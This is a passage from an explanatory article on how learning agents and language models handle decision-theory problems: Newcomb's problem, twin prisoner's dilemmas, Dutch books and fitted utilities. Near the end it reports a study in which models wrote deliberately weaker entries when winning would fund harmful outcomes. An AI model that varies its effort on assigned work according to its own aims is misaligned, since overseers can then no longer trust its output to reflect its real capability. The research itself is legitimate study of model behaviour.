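Let a be the learner's probability of going to Aleppo. Death goes there with the same probability, so Damascus is worth 10a and Aleppo is worth 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a. The two are equal when a is 2/3, at about 6.67 each. Going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy, and in this game it is also the best.

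A learner that always takes the act with the highest estimated payoff, apart from rare random trials, can't follow that policy because it never divides its choices two to one. While it favours Aleppo, it earns about 5 there and about 10 when it tries Damascus. Eventually its estimate for Damascus becomes the higher one, so it switches, earns almost nothing and goes back. If its estimates are plain averages and its trials become rarer, it spends nearly every round in Aleppo and averages about 5.

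A learner that varies its probabilities smoothly with its estimates does better, and in simulations it reliably found the 2/3 policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act problem in which such a learner almost certainly never settles, even though a ratifiable policy exists. A learner could avoid these failures by evaluating whole policies, as Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian program does in small problems, but it is unclear how practical this would be in large ones.

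### Language models on Newcomb's problem

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many arguments about decision theory. The main test of what they have learned is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Caspar Oesterheld, about predictors, copies and near-copies. According to Epoch AI, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers. For example, causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing.

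In a 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each picked FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. Earlier models already leaned away from CDT. In December 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors found that models that did well on the capability questions or on general tests were more likely to take one box. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

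*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, put Newcomb's problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box, whereas the largest group of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey, about 39%, took both. It is hard to tell why the models answer this way, but they may be repeating views from LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular. A reader of a similar test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", as people on that forum do.

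In the informal test, the models were also asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, which the post interprets as a sign that they had not been reasoning from principle. But DeepSeek's calculation is the one that EDT and FDT require. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and two are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. Grok 4 got about the same figures and still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends.

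Most of the models also gave smoking as their answer in the lesion case. The combination of one-boxing and smoking is consistent with FDT, but also with the version of EDT in which a craving already reveals the lesion. Someone who leans towards CDT but is unsure of it might also take one box for $1 million, because they would lose only $1,000 if one-boxing were wrong.

### Training a model against itself

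Training can change these attitudes, as the research note on Kimi showed. In the experiment, Kimi K2.6 played a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. Both players get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

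Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperating answer faces seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07 points, while a defecting answer faces eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore pushes the model towards defection, even though all 16 answers would earn 1 point each if they cooperated and nothing if they defected. As in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, this happens because the method compares single acts while the rest of the policy stays fixed.

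After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, the model said yes 18 times out of 20, up from none before training. But it never said yes when asked whether LessWrong, whose members mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.

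The experiment used a single model and an artificially simple set-up, chosen to make the effect easy to observe. Developers are unlikely to train commercial models on exact twin dilemmas, but other multi-agent training could have a similar, weaker effect.

### How models treat similar agents

A model can endorse a theory in discussion but not follow it when playing a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers per decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

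Six of the models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero above that. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

An EDT agent would also start cooperating once similarity passed some threshold set by the payoffs, and the models often reasoned this way in writing. They appealed to superrationality more often as similarity rose, in up to 96% of answers. Other results fit EDT less well. Three models cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were pure noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference.

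### Do their probabilities add up?

Coherence is easier to test than adherence to a particular decision theory, because the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges, usually with one question per session. They then calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers.

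In one especially incoherent case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A bookmaker could buy $1 bets on the two parts for 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the whole for 81.67 cents, keeping about 3.3 cents whatever the stock did.

The average profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when it also had to judge how two stocks would move together. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make its guaranteed losses ten times larger, and even a relevant news headline increased them. These answers would fail a strict Dutch book test, although nobody traded on them.

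### Do their preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

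Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, which hides any preference for a position. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured that preference separately. They had 12 models choose between investments described by expected return and risk, answering with a single letter. After correcting for position, they found few preference cycles, with transitivity scores from 0.857 to 1. But when both options were identical, seven models scored below 0.02 on a scale where 1 means treating the two letters alike. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

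Buchanan and Foster point out that a model loses nothing by having a position bias between identical options. The bias could matter when options are nearly equal. If a model favours whichever option comes first, an exploiter could always list the swap first and charge a small fee each time. The model would then lose money even though its averaged preferences contain no cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, which could lead to dynamic inconsistency. Hyperbolic discounting means dividing a sum due in n months by roughly 1 + kn, for some constant k. If k is 0.1, $1,500 in a year is worth $682 now, so an agent that discounts this way prefers $1,000 now. But $1,500 in six years is worth $183 and $1,000 in five years is worth $143, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,500. If it still discounts this way five years later, it will take the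 $1,000 instead. Mazeika and colleagues didn't observe such a reversal, because they compared only immediate sums with delayed ones.

Even when a model clearly violates expected utility theory, the reason can be unclear. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the choices in the Allais paradox usually count as a failure of independence, but the philosopher Isaac Levi explained them by incomplete preferences that respect independence. A model that made the same choices could fit either account. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-9B's preferences among gambles matched neither expected utility nor prospect theory, a standard account of how people treat risk.

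A utility function that predicts a model's choices may also have little influence on its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the models' new choices between outcomes. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Blind judges compared 8,400 pairs of entries and preferred the one written for the model's higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since telling them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the stated consequences sometimes affected their work.
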